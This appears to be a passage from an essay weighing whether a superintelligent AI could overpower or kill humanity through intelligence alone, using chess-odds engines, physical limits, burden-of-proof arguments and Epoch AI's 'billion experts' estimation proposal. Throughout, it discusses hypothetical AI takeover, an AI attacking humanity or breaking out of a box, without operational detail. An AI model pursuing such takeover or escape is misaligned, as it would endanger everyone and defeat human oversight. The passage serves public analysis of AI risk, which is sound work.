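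Hidden information can also help the less intelligent side. Chess has none, because both players can see the whole board. One commenter thought that controlling the weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead, however clever the forecaster. A much more skilled side will reliably do better over many attempts, but its skill may help little in a single attempt that depends on unknown facts.

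Leela has also had a lot of practice. By December 2025 its odds versions had played more than a million games, and the developers were still adjusting the settings. An AI that attacked humanity would be doing so for the first time. It could also face a far greater disadvantage in resources than a missing queen. If people caught the AI early, it would depend on them for electricity while every army in the world was against it, and titotal points out that it would be hard to use intelligence to stop a missile already heading for its servers.

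### Three kinds of limit

Some limits come from physical law or mathematics and bind any mind. For example, erasing a bit of information always gives off at least a certain amount of heat. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* calculates that a computer can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of energy, which would allow roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ basic calculations. Today's chips manage about 10¹³ calculations per joule. A superintelligence could not break this limit, but it could make its computers about three million times more efficient before reaching it. It might also avoid the limit by using computers that don't erase anything, if such machines are possible.

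Missing information limits an AI only until somebody gathers it. One of titotal's commenters mentions the positions of nuclear submarines. An AI with only old records could not work these out by thought alone, but it might learn them from the right sensors or from a naval officer who disclosed them. Because submarines move, it would need to keep getting new information.

Limits of present technique may be overcome at any time, without anyone breaking a law of nature or making a new observation. The best chess programs could not beat a grandmaster after starting without a knight until 2024. A few months after they did, Kaufman wrote, "We keep blowing by what we thought those limits were."

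Sceptics go wrong when they mistake this last kind for the first, as some did in 2008 over protein folding. A proof that a problem is computationally hard can lead to the same mistake, because it covers only the worst cases. Believers make the opposite mistake when they treat a missing fact as a puzzle that reasoning could solve. Leela's success is a reason to doubt forecasts about what skill can do with known rules, but it doesn't suggest that a better player could guess facts it has no evidence about.

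### Who has to prove what?

titotal answered the reader who had compared the problem to computer security with a deliberately silly example. Suppose he claimed that an AI shut in a box could kill everyone within a minute by making a burst of gamma rays. Somebody proves that it couldn't, and he replies that the AI is much smarter than he is and would think of something else. The same reply would rescue any claim at all. It would even rescue the opposite claim, because a defender could say that friendly AIs will think of some protection that nobody can yet imagine. Kraus makes a more modest version of this point when he notes that billions of capable AI agents might already exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side.

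The believers' best reply is that a defender has to block every route, while an attacker needs only one. People who list obstacles usually have a particular plan in mind, and ruling out that plan doesn't rule out the others.

Sceptics do better to look for something that every plan needs, such as energy, than to rebut plans one at a time. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand the physics of energy well enough to foresee the general options, so humans would probably have at least considered whatever method a superintelligence used to move power from place to place. Such conclusions cover plans that nobody has invented, but they tend to be weak. They show that the AI would need some physical means of killing people, but not that the means would have to be large or conspicuous.

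The burden of proof depends on the claim. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Anyone that confident needs positive reasons to think a workable route exists, not just the assertion that a superintelligence would find one. Someone who says no AI could ever kill every human by intelligence alone needs to identify a limit that applies to any mind, and nobody has identified one that rules out levels 2 to 4. A company that wants to build a superintelligence should have to show that it's safe, just as people expect engineers to show that a bridge will stand rather than asking the public to prove that it will fall. Kraus thinks the case for doom is unproven, but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

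### A billion experts

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to make the argument less abstract. Researchers would choose one technology, define it precisely, and state their assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what equipment they can use. For example, they might assume that each AI can do any job a person can do remotely and runs on a single high-end chip. They would then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. Binder's energy estimate is an example of this approach.

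Some people dismiss such exercises because engineers can't predict inventions. Epoch's best counterexample is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got there. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed v, and the rocket weighs m₀ with its fuel and m₁ without, then, ignoring gravity and air, it gains a speed of

v × ln(m₀/m₁)

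A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one. That is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre a second, so the fuelled rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much as the empty one. Epoch admits that it picked a successful example and that failed ones might look worse. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that spaceflight was possible. Epoch wants to estimate how long a development will take, and nobody could have worked out from his equation that spaceflight would take 41 years.

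Epoch proposes modeling AIs that are only as good as top human experts, which would answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion of those AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too, because they could follow the same steps even if they found nothing better. This holds only if the smarter AIs are as numerous and have the same equipment. A smarter AI might need more computing power, so the same chips might run fewer copies.

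Even if a billion expert AIs couldn't build the machines, smarter ones might find a route that the experts had missed. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that gunpowder couldn't power a rocket into space, and an engineer who knew of no other fuel might have concluded that space travel was impossible. But if the experts failed because of a physical law, any mind that tried the same method would fail too.

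Even a failed estimate would narrow the dispute. Suppose researchers found that a billion experts would need 12 years, ten of them spent waiting for one round of experiments after another. Faster thinking could then save at most two years. Anyone who expected a superintelligence to finish in one year would have to explain how it could manage with far fewer rounds, and people could check that explanation against laboratory results.

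Assumptions about equipment matter as much as the number of AIs when estimating what intelligence can do alone. A billion experts running on a billion high-end chips already have enormous resources. An estimate for one AI with an internet connection and a small budget would be more relevant, but nobody seems to have published one.
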